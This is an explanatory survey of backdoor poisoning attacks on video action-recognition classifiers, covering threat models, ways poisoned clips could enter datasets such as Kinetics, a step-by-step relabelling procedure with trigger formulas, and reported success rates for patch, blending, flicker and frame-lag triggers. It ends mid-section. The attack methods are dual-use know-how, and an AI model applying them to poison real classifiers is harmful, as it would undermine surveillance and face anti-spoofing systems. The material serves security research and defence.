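# Backdoor poisoning attacks on video classifiers: how trigger patterns are planted in training data

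## Video classifiers, backdoors and the attacker's position

In a backdoor poisoning attack on a video classifier, the attacker adds altered clips to the training set. The resulting model labels ordinary video about as accurately as one trained on clean data, but when a clip contains a pattern chosen by the attacker (the trigger), the model outputs a class the attacker picked in advance (the target class). Most of the research concerns action recognition, which means assigning a clip to one of a fixed list of human actions, such as "biking" or "punch". In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe two possible harms: a surveillance system that overlooks a crime and a sign-language system that confuses "help" with "fine".

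### From a video to a clip

A clip is the short sequence of frames that a model takes as one input. It is a four-dimensional block of numbers, with dimensions for frames, height, width and colour. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, contains about 4.8 million numbers. The model uses these numbers to compute one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability.

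Most videos are longer and larger than this block, so the software has to select part of each one. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) used a typical procedure for their model I3D in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*. During training, they resized each video until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut a 224 × 224 square from a random place and took 64 frames (about two and a half seconds) from a random starting point. They also mirrored videos at random and looped those that were too short. The same video therefore yields a slightly different clip each time it is used.

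Clip selection and cropping are less random in testing than in training. Carreira and Zisserman ran I3D over the central square of the whole video and averaged the predictions. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, took ten clips spread evenly over the video, cut three squares from each and averaged the 30 results. Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, used only one clip from the middle of the video and cut three squares from it. An attacker has to account for both sampling and cropping. A trigger placed in a single frame may never be sampled, as Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Look, Listen, and Attack*, and cropping may remove a trigger in the corner.

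Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the labelled clips. For a clip x with label y, the loss is −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A poisoner exploits the fact that the model can lower the loss by using any feature that goes along with the label, whether or not that feature is part of the action in the clip.

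Researchers with small datasets seldom start from random weights. They usually take a model already trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips in 400 action classes, and continue training it on their own data. This can raise accuracy substantially. When Carreira and Zisserman started from weights learned on still images, the two-stream version of I3D, which also receives a computed map of the motion between frames, reached 93.4% accuracy on the standard dataset UCF-101 and 66.4% on another, HMDB-51. When they trained on Kinetics before training on these datasets, I3D models reached 98.0% and 80.9%.

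### Models and datasets

The models that recur in the backdoor papers differ mainly in how they handle time. CNN+LSTM runs an image network on each frame and passes the results in order to a recurrent network, which carries a memory from frame to frame. I3D "inflates" the square filters of an image network into cubes, so each filter spans several frames as well as a patch of the picture. R(2+1)D, which Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, splits each cubic filter into a spatial step followed by a temporal one. S3D makes the same split inside I3D. According to *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017), this cut the model from 12.1 to 8.8 million weights and raised its accuracy on Kinetics from 71.1% to 72.2%.

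SlowFast has two pathways. In a typical set-up, one receives 4 frames and the other 32 from the same 64-frame clip. TSM keeps the computationally light two-dimensional filters of an image network and shifts a small portion of the network's intermediate features to neighbouring frames (*TSM*, 2018). TimeSformer, by Bertasius and colleagues, cuts every frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels instead of using such filters. It compares each patch first with patches at the same position in other frames, then with the other patches in its own frame.

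How much video classifiers rely on changes between frames depends on the dataset. When Bertasius and colleagues removed all comparisons across frames from TimeSformer, its accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell only from 78.0% to 76.9%. On Something-Something-V2, where temporal order matters far more, it fell from 59.5% to 36.6%. A classifier can therefore do well on a standard benchmark largely from the content of single frames. A frame-wise trigger, which is added to each frame separately as if it were a still image, could plausibly work on video too.

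Most of the experiments use two small datasets, UCF-101 and HMDB-51. UCF-101 has 101 classes and about 27 hours of user-uploaded video (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, *UCF101*, 2012). Kay, Carreira and colleagues noted in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) that UCF-101's 13,320 clips come from only about 2,500 videos, and that seven clips show the same person brushing their hair. UCF-101 frames measure 240 × 320 pixels, and the three recommended training and test splits keep related clips in the same set (*Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods*, 2016). HMDB-51 has 51 classes and 6,766 clips taken from films and YouTube (*Co-segmentation Inspired Attention Module for Video-based Computer Vision Tasks*, 2021).

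Kay and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the usefulness of UCF-101 and HMDB-51 was "now expiring" because the datasets were too small for deep networks. The backdoor papers of 2020 and 2023 still rely on them. Their size affects how to read a poisoning rate, the share of training clips that are poisoned, because papers quote it both for a single class and for the whole dataset. An average UCF-101 class has about 130 clips, including test clips, so poisoning 30% of one class means poisoning at most about 40 clips, or roughly 0.3% of the whole dataset.

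### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model assign inputs containing the trigger to the attacker's class without changing how it classifies other inputs. Hammoud and colleagues define f as the trained model, G as the operation that adds the trigger to a clip, and t as the target class. The attacker wants f(G(x)) = t for every clean clip x, while f(x) remains the correct class.

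Two measures show whether a backdoor attack has met its aim. The attack success rate is the share of test clips from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. Clips from the target class are excluded because a correct answer on them would look like a success. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test clips without the trigger, usually compared with that of the same model trained on clean data. In one of Hammoud and colleagues' experiments on UCF-101, I3D had an accuracy of 93.95% after clean training. After training with a small patch as the trigger, the attack success rate was 99.63% and clean accuracy was still 93.95%, so testing clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

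The attack success rate can mislead on its own, because some alterations push clips towards a particular class even in an unpoisoned model. Testing the trigger on a model trained on clean data gives a baseline for comparison. In their main results, Hammoud and colleagues report the clean model's accuracy but not its attack success rate.

Backdoors are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly at test time so that a normally trained model misreads them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares adversarial examples to bugs in non-malicious models. An attacker using them has to search for a change that fools the existing model, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger and use training to link it to the error. The two can overlap. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a trigger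 patch computed from a clean model to push clips of every class towards the target class. Such a universal adversarial trigger is partly an adversarial example, so its effect can be separated from that of the poisoning only by also testing it on an unpoisoned model.

Poisoning can also damage a model without planting a backdoor. Gu and colleagues cite an attack by Shen and colleagues on a system that many users train together. By poisoning 10% of the data, the attacker made the system misclassify one class with a 99% success rate. This damage appears on ordinary inputs, so a routine check on held-out data would probably expose it, but the same check would not expose a backdoor.

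*BadNets* began research on backdoors in neural networks. Gu and colleagues first trained a classifier of handwritten digits to misclassify images with a small mark in the corner. They then trained a classifier of American traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one percentage point. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the model on Swedish signs, and the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average. They assumed the attacker was either a company that trains models for others or someone who puts a finished model online for download. Poisoned training data was mainly this attacker's tool for producing the model.

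### What the attacker knows and controls

Later authors moved the attacker to other places in the production of a video classifier, and their results depend on the place they chose.

Li and colleagues describe a relabelling attack by an outside contributor who knows the list of classes but not which model the victim will train. The contributor collects clips from every class except the target, adds the trigger, falsely labels the clips as the target class and gets them into the training set. In the experiments, though, the researchers used 20% of the training clips in every class, which is a lot for one contributor. They also inserted the trigger after reducing each video to the 32 frames that the model would receive, but a contributor who submits a whole video cannot choose those frames.

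Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows more but is more restricted in what they can change. The attacker has the training data and knows the architecture of the victim's network, but no other details of the training. They can therefore train a clean model with the same architecture and use it to compute a trigger. They must keep every label correct, so they add the trigger only to clips that truly belong to the target class, which makes this a clean-label attack. Li and colleagues call the assumed access to the training set impractical. That objection is strong for a company's private recordings but fairly weak for a public dataset, which anyone can download.

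In Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection*, the attacker is a hired data collector. The classifier guards a face-recognition system by deciding whether the camera has a living person in front of it or a recording of one, and the attack succeeds when a recording passes as live. The trainer, "Alice", chooses the model and runs the training herself. She inspects the data she has bought and throws out anything mislabelled, so the collector, "Eve", can only make inconspicuous changes to genuine videos of living people. Eve needs to see only the videos she alters in the simpler version of the attack, but she needs to see all of the data in the stronger version, where she picks the videos that are hardest to classify.

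Hammoud and colleagues returned to the threat model of *BadNets*, in which the attacker is someone the victim hires to train the model. The victim hands over the data and the choice of network, gets back a finished model and tests it on a private set of clips. The attacker controls the labels, the training and the processing of the video. If the model works on 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, the attacker can prepare a triggered clip of that size, which reaches the model without sampling or cropping. Hammoud and colleagues note that a deployed system might prevent this by requiring longer videos.

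A success rate above 99% for the hired trainer is therefore weak evidence of what an outside contributor could do. Assumptions about the victim matter as well. Guo and colleagues criticise Xie and colleagues for assuming, in an earlier attack, that the victim freezes most of a pretrained network and trains only the final layer, which an attacker usually cannot dictate.

### Routes into a real dataset

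An attacker's most direct route is to upload a video and wait for someone to collect it. To build the Kinetics dataset, Kay and colleagues found candidates by matching the titles of YouTube videos, which uploaders write, against a list of actions. They then used image classifiers to locate the likely moment of the action and asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, whether they could see a human performing it. They normally asked five workers about each clip and required at least three positive answers. The team kept one clip per video, removed near-duplicates and filtered the rest by hand.

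The workers would probably reject a falsely labelled clip, but they might well accept one that shows the right action and also carries a faint trigger, because they were asked only about the action. Even then, the uploader could not count on the clip being selected. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reports that when clips were added to the 123 rarest classes for the 2020 edition, between 2% and 38% of candidate clips reached the dataset, depending on the class.

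An attacker may also be able to replace data after the curators have checked it. The makers of Kinetics publish a list of YouTube addresses with the start and end time of each clip, and users download the footage themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines the risks of distributing datasets as links. In what the paper calls split-view poisoning, the content behind a link changes between the day the curators check it and the day a user downloads it. Many links in large image collections point to web domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone may buy those domains and serve other pictures from them. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, would have cost $60. The original label stays in place even if the new picture doesn't match it, and no annotator checks it again.

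Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains and returned an error message to every request, so they poisoned no data. Across the ten datasets, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with. They proposed that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks. They also described frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, with Wikipedia as the main example.

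All of these datasets consist of images or text, and the domain trick does not work on Kinetics because its links all lead to YouTube. An uploader also cannot swap in another video at the same address, since every new upload gets a new address, according to YouTube's *Replace or delete your video*. The only change to existing footage that the page lists is trimming, which could shift the labelled interval onto the wrong moment but would not add a pattern to the frames.

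Another weakness of link lists is that videos disappear. By October 2020, Smaira and colleagues could find only 89% of the Kinetics-400 training clips. Users have turned to stored copies instead. Voxel51's *Kinetics 700-2020* explains that the Common Visual Data Foundation hosts Kinetics on Amazon's cloud service. Universities also keep copies, such as the one on the University of Washington's computing clusters that Hyak's *Kinetics Dataset* describes. A stored copy protects users from later changes on YouTube, but they have to trust whoever made and keeps it. A published hash would help here too, if the curators computed it from the original files.

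The remaining routes avoid the public web. A company that buys recordings or labels from a contractor is in Alice's position, and if the contractor assigns the labels, relabelling is also possible. The attacker may instead leave the victim's data alone and publish a trained model that already contains the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) lists two ways to mount a backdoor attack, manipulating training data and releasing a model with a hidden trigger, and cites work that extends such attacks from video classification to object detection and video generation. Released models are an obvious concern for action recognition because many projects start from weights that someone else trained on Kinetics. The Swedish traffic sign experiment in *BadNets* suggests that a backdoor can partly survive retraining, although it used still images.

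No real case of a poisoned video classifier appears in this research, which runs from 2020 to the end of 2025. In the attacks it covers, researchers poisoned their own data and trained their own models on it in the laboratory. The lack of real cases is weak evidence that none exist, because an untriggered backdoor doesn't change a model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues likewise knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset when they wrote in 2023. They searched CC3M, an older set of captioned images, for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. Comparing the images by visual similarity, they found one suspect, a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M and did not search any video dataset.

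## Planting a trigger by relabelling clips

In a relabelling attack, the attacker adds the trigger to clips from other classes and gives them the target class's label. This requires no special training method or knowledge of the model. Gu and colleagues used the attack on still images in 2017, and it remains a standard test in image research. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) applies it with a 3 × 3-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that combining a small patch with relabelling gives very high attack success rates in image classification and preserves accuracy on clean images.

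The first paper on video backdoors, from 2020, concluded that image attacks are far less effective on video. A second paper, from 2023, found success rates close to 100%. Both results can be right, because the two teams handled the labels differently.

### The procedure step by step

The attacker first chooses a target class t. In most of the experiments, t is the first class in the dataset, which on UCF-101 is "ApplyEyeMakeup".

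The attacker next chooses which classes to take clips from. Li and colleagues alter clips from every class except the target, so that the trigger will later work on any kind of video, and call this an all-to-one attack. An attacker might prefer a narrower attack, as in the stop sign experiment in *BadNets*, where the model had to misread only one kind of sign. Li and colleagues think a narrower attack would be more practical against sign-language translation, where confusing a few words is enough, but they doubt that a few classes would supply enough clips to teach the model the trigger. UCF-101 has fewer than a hundred training clips per class on average.

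The attacker then adds the trigger to each chosen clip. For a patch, the formula is

x̃ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where x is the original clip, p the patch and x̃ the poisoned clip. The mask m is 1 at the pixels under the patch and 0 everywhere else, and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Under the patch the original values vanish and those of p replace them, while the rest of the frame stays as it was. With a fractional mask the same formula describes blending. Li and colleagues mixed a picture of Hello Kitty into every frame with a weight of 0.15, so each pixel kept 85% of its own value and took 15% from the picture.

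Finally, the attacker changes the label of every poisoned clip to t and mixes these clips with the clean ones. If B is the operation that adds a trigger of any kind and v is a clip from another class, the training set becomes

D_train = D_clean ∪ {(B(v), t)}

The braces contain all the pairs of a poisoned clip and its false label. Read literally, the formula adds these clips to a clean dataset, making it larger. Hammoud and colleagues instead alter a part D_p of the existing dataset D and define the poisoning rate as α = |D_p| / |D|. Each poisoned clip replaces its original, so the dataset stays the same size. This difference slightly affects comparisons of poisoning rates, because if an attacker adds poisoned clips equal to 10% of the clean set, they make up only about 9% of the enlarged set.

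Training then runs as usual. The average loss over the mixed dataset is

L = (1 − α)·L_clean + α·L_poisoned

where L_clean and L_poisoned are the average losses on clean and poisoned clips. The training software doesn't distinguish the two terms, and a model that ignores the trigger keeps a high loss on the poisoned share. The attacker in *BadNets* was also free to change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but relabelling requires neither. Hammoud and colleagues kept the default training configuration of MMAction2, a public library for video recognition, apart from the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

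### A worked example on UCF-101

For example, a trigger patch of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner of every 224 × 224 frame covers 400 of the frame's 50,176 pixels, or 0.8% of the whole clip. A viewer could easily see a bright square of this size, but it hides almost none of the action.

The first of UCF-101's three standard splits has 9,537 training clips, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, so a poisoning rate of 10% of the training set means about 954 poisoned clips. For example, the attacker might add the square to a clip of archery and change its label to "ApplyEyeMakeup", though the clip still shows archery.

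In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the target class, "ApplyEyeMakeup", had only 101 training clips. Adding 954 relabelled clips would bring it to 1,055, and about nine in ten would show something other than eye make-up. If the poisoned clips replace their originals, the other 100 classes would shrink to about 85 clips each on average. The target class would then make up 11% of the training set, compared with 1% for an average class.

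This would be easy to notice without a sophisticated defence. Soomro and colleagues built every class from 25 groups of four to seven clips, and each standard split uses 18 of those groups for training, as *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* explains. A genuine class can therefore have between 72 and 126 training clips. A class with 1,055 has more than eight times the maximum, so counting the clips per class would expose it, as would watching a handful of its clips. Zhao and colleagues likewise thought that simple filtering or human inspection could easily detect relabelling in general.

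How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. A hired trainer returns only the finished model, so the victim never sees the poisoned dataset. An outside contributor is far more exposed, because the victim can check the class sizes before training. At the 20% rate that Li and colleagues used, the target class on this split would grow to roughly 2,000 clips, which would give the victim good reason to stop.

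Counting the clips in each class works well as a safeguard on UCF-101 because its classes are fairly even in size. In a dataset where some classes are ten times as large as others, an enlarged class would attract less attention, and in any dataset a small enough number of false labels could be lost in the normal variation. But the main results on image triggers come from attacks at 10% and 20%, where neither uneven classes nor a small number of false labels would explain a failure to notice the attack.

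### Five image triggers on video

Hammoud and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023 and was part of a workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2024, gave the relabelling attack its broadest test on video. They took five triggers from research on still images:

- a patch in the frame, as in *BadNets*
- a second image blended into the frame
- a sinusoidal signal, which lays faint regular stripes of light and dark over the frame
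- a warping of the frame, which shifts its content slightly and adds no pattern of its own
- a frequency change, for which the attacker writes the frame as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, strengthens one of medium and one of high frequency, and converts the result back into pixels.

Each trigger had a static and a dynamic version. The static version altered every frame in exactly the same way. The dynamic version varied the alteration from frame to frame: the patch moved, the stripes changed their spacing, the warping followed a new field and the frequency change affected different components. For blending, the static version used a fixed image and the dynamic version used random noise that was new in every frame, so the two versions differ in the pattern itself as well as in how it changes.

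Even when the patch is "dynamic" and moves, every frame contains it, so a model could recognise it without comparing frames. Both the static and dynamic versions are therefore frame-wise triggers. Hammoud and colleagues also tried lag, motion blur and compression glitches, which are more specific to video.

The main experiments used I3D, pretrained on Kinetics-400 and fine-tuned on 32-frame clips from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics-400 with actions that can also be recognised by ear. The attack poisoned 10% of the whole training set and targeted the first class. The trigger appeared in all 32 frames in both training and testing. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, with the static version first and the dynamic version second.

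| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.63 / 99.97 | 98.89 / 99.54 | 99.09 / 99.74 |
| Blending | 99.26 / 99.44 | 86.73 / 95.95 | 97.54 / 95.79 |
| Stripes | 99.97 / 100.00 | 99.80 / 100.00 | 99.87 / 100.00 |
| Warping | 99.84 / 99.79 | 99.61 / 99.80 | 99.09 / 99.61 |
| Frequency change | 99.34 / 99.34 | 97.52 / 98.69 | 97.86 / 95.27 |

Of the 30 results, 29 are above 95%, and the exception is the static blended image on HMDB-51, at 86.73%. On a test set the size of UCF-101's, a success rate of 99.63% means the patch failed on about 14 of some 3,700 clips.

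Poisoning changed clean accuracy little. On UCF-101, the poisoned models scored between 93.95% and 94.29%, against 93.95% for the clean model. On HMDB-51, the smallest of the three datasets, all ten poisoned models scored slightly below the clean model's 69.59%, with the largest loss, 2.6 percentage points, for dynamic blending. On Kinetics-Sounds, all ten scored slightly above the clean model's 81.41%. This is weak evidence that poisoning improves a classifier, because all ten were compared with the same clean model, and a slightly poor training run for that model could make every poisoned model look better by comparison.

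The attack succeeded on Kinetics-Sounds even though the model had learned these classes with their correct labels from Kinetics-400 before the poisoned training began.

Hammoud and colleagues write that dynamic triggers almost always improve both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Their figures support the claim about success better than the one about accuracy. Success rose in 11 of the 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one, while clean accuracy rose in only five and fell in eight. Most of the differences are below one percentage point, and with one figure per setting they can't be distinguished from ordinary variation between training runs. The one large gain, from 86.73% to 95.95% for blending on HMDB-51, comes from comparing a picture with random noise, so it may not be due to varying the trigger. A cautious reading is that varying the trigger has little effect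 when it is in every frame and the success rate is already near its ceiling.

### Other models and a second laboratory

The effect also appeared in networks other than I3D when Hammoud and colleagues repeated the test on UCF-101 with SlowFast and TSM, using three of the five image triggers. On SlowFast, the success rates were 99.47% for the patch, 99.97% for the stripes and 98.52% for the frequency change. On TSM, they were 97.78%, 99.47% and 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. The two networks process time quite differently, so a trigger present in every frame apparently does not depend on a particular way of combining frames.

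Li and colleagues come close to providing an independent check, because they compared their own attack with the same five kinds of trigger. Their experiment isn't an exact replication, though. They trained SlowFast on UCF-101 for 10 passes over the data, while Hammoud and colleagues used 40 for their UCF-101 models. Their clean model reached only 84.5% accuracy, compared with 96.7% in the earlier work. They also poisoned more of the data and adjusted the triggers until the attacks were effective.

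Four of the five triggers again succeeded on more than 95% of clips: 98.6% for the patch, 99.4% for blending, 99.9% for the stripes and 95.3% for warping. The frequency change reached only 83.4%. It also reduced clean accuracy to 76.6%, almost eight points below the clean model, while the other triggers reduced it by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The broad finding held in a second laboratory with a weaker model, but clean accuracy is not "almost unchanged" for every trigger and training set-up.

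Hammoud and colleagues call blending and the frequency change generally imperceptible. Li and colleagues agree about the frequency change but count blending, along with the patch, the stripes and warping, among the triggers that are relatively obvious to the eye. Automatic image-similarity scores don't settle how visible a trigger is. Li and colleagues point out that a 21 × 21 pixel patch scores very well on average because it leaves 99% of the frame unchanged. When they compared small windows of the frame separately, the worst window scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical. Visibility may matter less for a relabelling attack, because a reviewer who misses the trigger can still see that a clip labelled as eye make-up shows archery.

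### Why the first study found the opposite

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues had found image triggers much less effective. They also used I3D, trained first on Kinetics-400 and then on UCF-101, and put a patch into the frames. The attack success rate was 0.0% with a fixed patch of 20 × 20 pixels and 2.2% with a patch of random values that changed from frame to frame. On HMDB-51, both rates were 0.0%.

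The decisive difference is that Zhao and colleagues kept the labels correct. They put the patch into 30 of the target class's own 101 clips. Training on these clips does little to make the model learn the patch, because the make-up, the face and the brush already predict the label "ApplyEyeMakeup", as they do in the 71 clips without a patch. In a relabelling attack, the poisoned clips show archery, skiing and many other actions under one label, and the trigger is what they have in common. Zhao and colleagues wrote that correct labels make an attack much harder because the trigger is no longer strongly associated with the target class, and that the network may filter it out as irrelevant.

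Zhao and colleagues nevertheless concluded more broadly that existing image backdoor attacks are "far less effective on videos". Their evidence came from an image attack by Turner and colleagues, which also keeps labels correct and combines a patch with small changes to the rest of the picture. They poisoned 30% of the target class in each test and made the conditions progressively harder. The attack succeeded on 78.2% of test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on 43.7% from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It succeeded 25.2% of the time on ten classes of larger photographs, 47.2% on ten classes of the video dataset UCF-101, and 1.1% on all 101 UCF-101 classes.

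These figures don't fit well with the claim that video is the obstacle. When both datasets had ten classes, the attack did better on video than on photographs of the same resolution. Going from ten classes to 101 ruined the attack on video, and a similar increase had already cut its success almost in half on the tiny pictures. The datasets and models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but having many classes with few examples in each looks like a bigger problem for this attack than the time dimension.

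Hammoud and colleagues presented their results as contrary to this conclusion and complained that it had "stunted" research on video backdoors. They are right to dispute its broad wording, but they didn't overturn the experiment behind it, since all their attacks on video changed the labels. They also acknowledged that the earlier paper covered only visible patches with correct labels. Zhao and colleagues never ran a relabelling attack on video because they considered it too easy to detect.

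The two attacks also differed in how many clips were poisoned. Hammoud and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set, or about 950 clips on UCF-101, while Zhao and colleagues' 30 clips are only 0.3% of it. Some of the gap between 0.0% and 99.63% could come from having more than thirty times as many poisoned clips. An attacker who keeps labels correct cannot poison 950 clips, because the target class has only about a hundred genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues did vary the share of the class they poisoned, and the image attack remained weak. Neither team ran the reverse experiment, with only 30 relabelled clips. Given how training works, the labels are more likely to be the main cause, but these two papers don't show how much each factor contributes.

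Hammoud and colleagues did not test their triggers on an unpoisoned model, but the failed attack partly fills that gap. Zhao and colleagues' fixed patch moved no clips into the target class, even after appearing 30 times in training. If similar patches behave the same way, a plain patch alone moves almost no clips into the target class, and nearly all of the 99.63% comes from the poisoning. The same inference would be shaky for warping or stripes, which alter the whole frame.

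Relabelling works on action recognition, but not on every video task. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* reports tests on models such as SAM2, which trace the outline of an object that the user has marked. The researchers added classic image triggers to the frames and replaced the correct outline with a false one, the nearest equivalent of a false label. The plain patch attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, because the models' output still depended mainly on the user's mark, not the trigger. A video classifier gets no such mark, so its output depends only on the clip.

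## Triggers that use time

A model could recognise any of the five image triggers from a single frame, even when the attacker varied them over the clip. Other triggers exist only in how a clip changes over time, so the model has to compare frames to learn them.

A fixed patch in every frame requires the model to use the least information about time, and a moving patch requires little more, because convolutional filters respond to a pattern anywhere in the frame. The model would have to track the movement only if clean clips contained the same patch standing still, and the clean clips in Hammoud and colleagues' experiments did not.

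A temporal trigger is a change over time that cannot be detected from a single frame. For example, if an attacker swaps the second and fifth frames of a clip, the poisoned clip still contains the same frames as the original. A model that scores each frame separately and averages the scores would give both clips the same result, so it could never learn this trigger. To learn it, a model needs a component that compares frames, such as I3D's 3D convolutional filters, the memory of an LSTM or the features that TSM passes to neighbouring frames.

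In practice the boundary is less sharp, because many triggers that unfold over time also leave a trace in single frames.

### A wave of brightness

In *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection* (2019), Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues used a time-based trigger to attack a face anti-spoofing system, trying to make a recording pass as a live person. Their attack came before the 2020 work that Zhao and colleagues presented as "the first video backdoor attack".

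The attacker plays the recording on a phone or tablet, and the system films that screen, so the trigger has to survive changes in angle, distance and exposure. A patch in the corner might end up rotated, shrunk or outside the picture. Bhalerao and colleagues therefore varied the brightness of whole frames over time, a pattern that remains when the screen is tilted or moved. They took the idea from methods for watermarking digital cinema.

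The trigger changes frame x_j, the j-th frame of the video, as follows:

B(x_j) = (1 − Δ)·x_j + Δ·sin(2πωj / FPS)·x_j

Here FPS is the number of frames per second, ω is the number of oscillations per second and Δ is the strength of the wave. The trigger multiplies every pixel in a frame by the same factor, which rises and falls between 1 − 2Δ and 1. At Δ = 0.1, a pixel with the value 200 varies between 160 and 200.

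The factor averages 1 − Δ over a full cycle, so the trigger also darkens the clip slightly overall. A model could detect that darkening without comparing frames. But it would be an unreliable signal at low strength, because genuine recordings also differ in brightness.

The data came from Replay-Attack, which has 1,300 clips of attempts to deceive a face-recognition system with 50 people's identities. The classifier was much smaller than I3D. Each input was 12 frames of a cropped face, 64 × 64 pixels each, taken from every second frame of a clip, so it covered about a second. Two three-dimensional convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 filters, processed overlapping groups of three frames, and an LSTM with six units then processed the results in order. Trained on clean data, this model misclassified 1.2% of live sequences and 3.5% of spoofed ones.

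In the relabelling version, Bhalerao and colleagues added the wave to spoofed sequences and labelled them as live. They applied the wave to the full video before extracting the 12-frame inputs, so the model had to detect the rhythm in inputs that could start at any point in the wave.

They tried poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5% and concluded that 3% could be enough, especially if the attacker used a stronger wave in testing than in training. They define the rate as a share of the spoofed sequences, but also describe it as a share of the training data. At a 10% poisoning rate, a strength as low as Δ = 0.025, which dims the picture by at most 5%, could work. Raising the training strength above about 0.10 helped little.

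Faster waves worked better. At a poisoning rate of 20% and Δ = 0.2, every frequency from 4 oscillations per second upwards gave a 100% attack success rate. The network's design probably explains this. The first filters process three frames at a time, and the model received about 12 frames per second, so a wave of 4 oscillations per second completes a cycle in three frames. A wave of one oscillation per second changes far less over three frames. Overall darkening can't explain the difference, because both waves darken a one-second input by the same average amount.

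The attack reached 100% success at Δ = 0.2, where the brightness falls to 60% of its original value and recovers at least four times a second. A viewer would almost certainly notice this flicker. The evidence that the wave can be faint comes from a different setting.

Bhalerao and colleagues imitated filming from a screen by rotating test videos by up to 15 degrees, scaling them by up to 20% and skewing them slightly. This did not reduce the attack's success rate. Changing the contrast curve lowered it slightly, and correcting the white balance raised it a little. They made all these changes in software and did not film a real screen.

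The experiment also had only two classes, and a strong enough flicker could make even an unpoisoned model make mistakes. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledged that only a test with many classes would show whether the method extends to other video classifiers. Two members of the team, Tondi and Barni, later worked with Guo on a trigger that varies colour instead of brightness over time.

### Faults that look ordinary

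Hammoud and colleagues extended tests of time-based triggers to classifiers with many classes. They looked for triggers that a viewer would mistake for a technical fault, and chose frame lag (stuttering video), motion blur and the picture corruption caused by faulty compression. They used the same set-up as for their image triggers.

These faults affected only a few frames of each clip, while the image triggers ran through the whole clip. According to the supplement by Hammoud and colleagues, blur and compression glitches affected five frames, and the lag affected two frames on UCF-101 and three on the other datasets. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

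| Trigger | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, Kinetics-Sounds | SlowFast, UCF-101 | TSM, UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.20 | 98.76 | 98.19 | 99.97 | 97.96 |
| Motion blur | 99.92 | 97.52 | 99.22 | 99.55 | 99.39 |
| Compression glitch | 99.87 | 99.22 | 98.51 | 99.76 | 98.97 |

Clean accuracy changed by no more than about 1.6 percentage points. The largest loss came from frame lag on HMDB-51, where accuracy fell from 69.59% to 68.04%.

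Blur and compression glitches are visible in a single frame, so high success with them is weak evidence that models learn changes over time. Frame lag is better evidence because, if it repeats earlier frames as its name suggests, each frame looks normal and only the lack of movement between neighbouring frames reveals the trigger. I3D learned this trigger, and so did TSM, which has two-dimensional filters but shifts features between frames, which can let it respond when two neighbouring frames match.

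Hammoud and colleagues did not test these faults on an unpoisoned model either. Blur could make a clean model misclassify some clips, but it would be unlikely to make the model assign nearly all of them to the first class on three datasets. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from the poisoning.

A natural-looking trigger can also occur by accident. A video that stutters because of a poor connection, for example, might activate the backdoor and draw the victim's attention. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, which suggests that this seldom happened in the test sets, but curated clips probably stutter less than live camera feeds. Making the trigger look natural also doesn't hide the false label on a poisoned clip.

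### A pattern built from frequencies

Li and colleagues wanted a trigger that spreads over the whole clip and is too faint to see. Their method, published in 2023 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, treats the clip as a three-dimensional block (time, height and width) and alters its frequencies.

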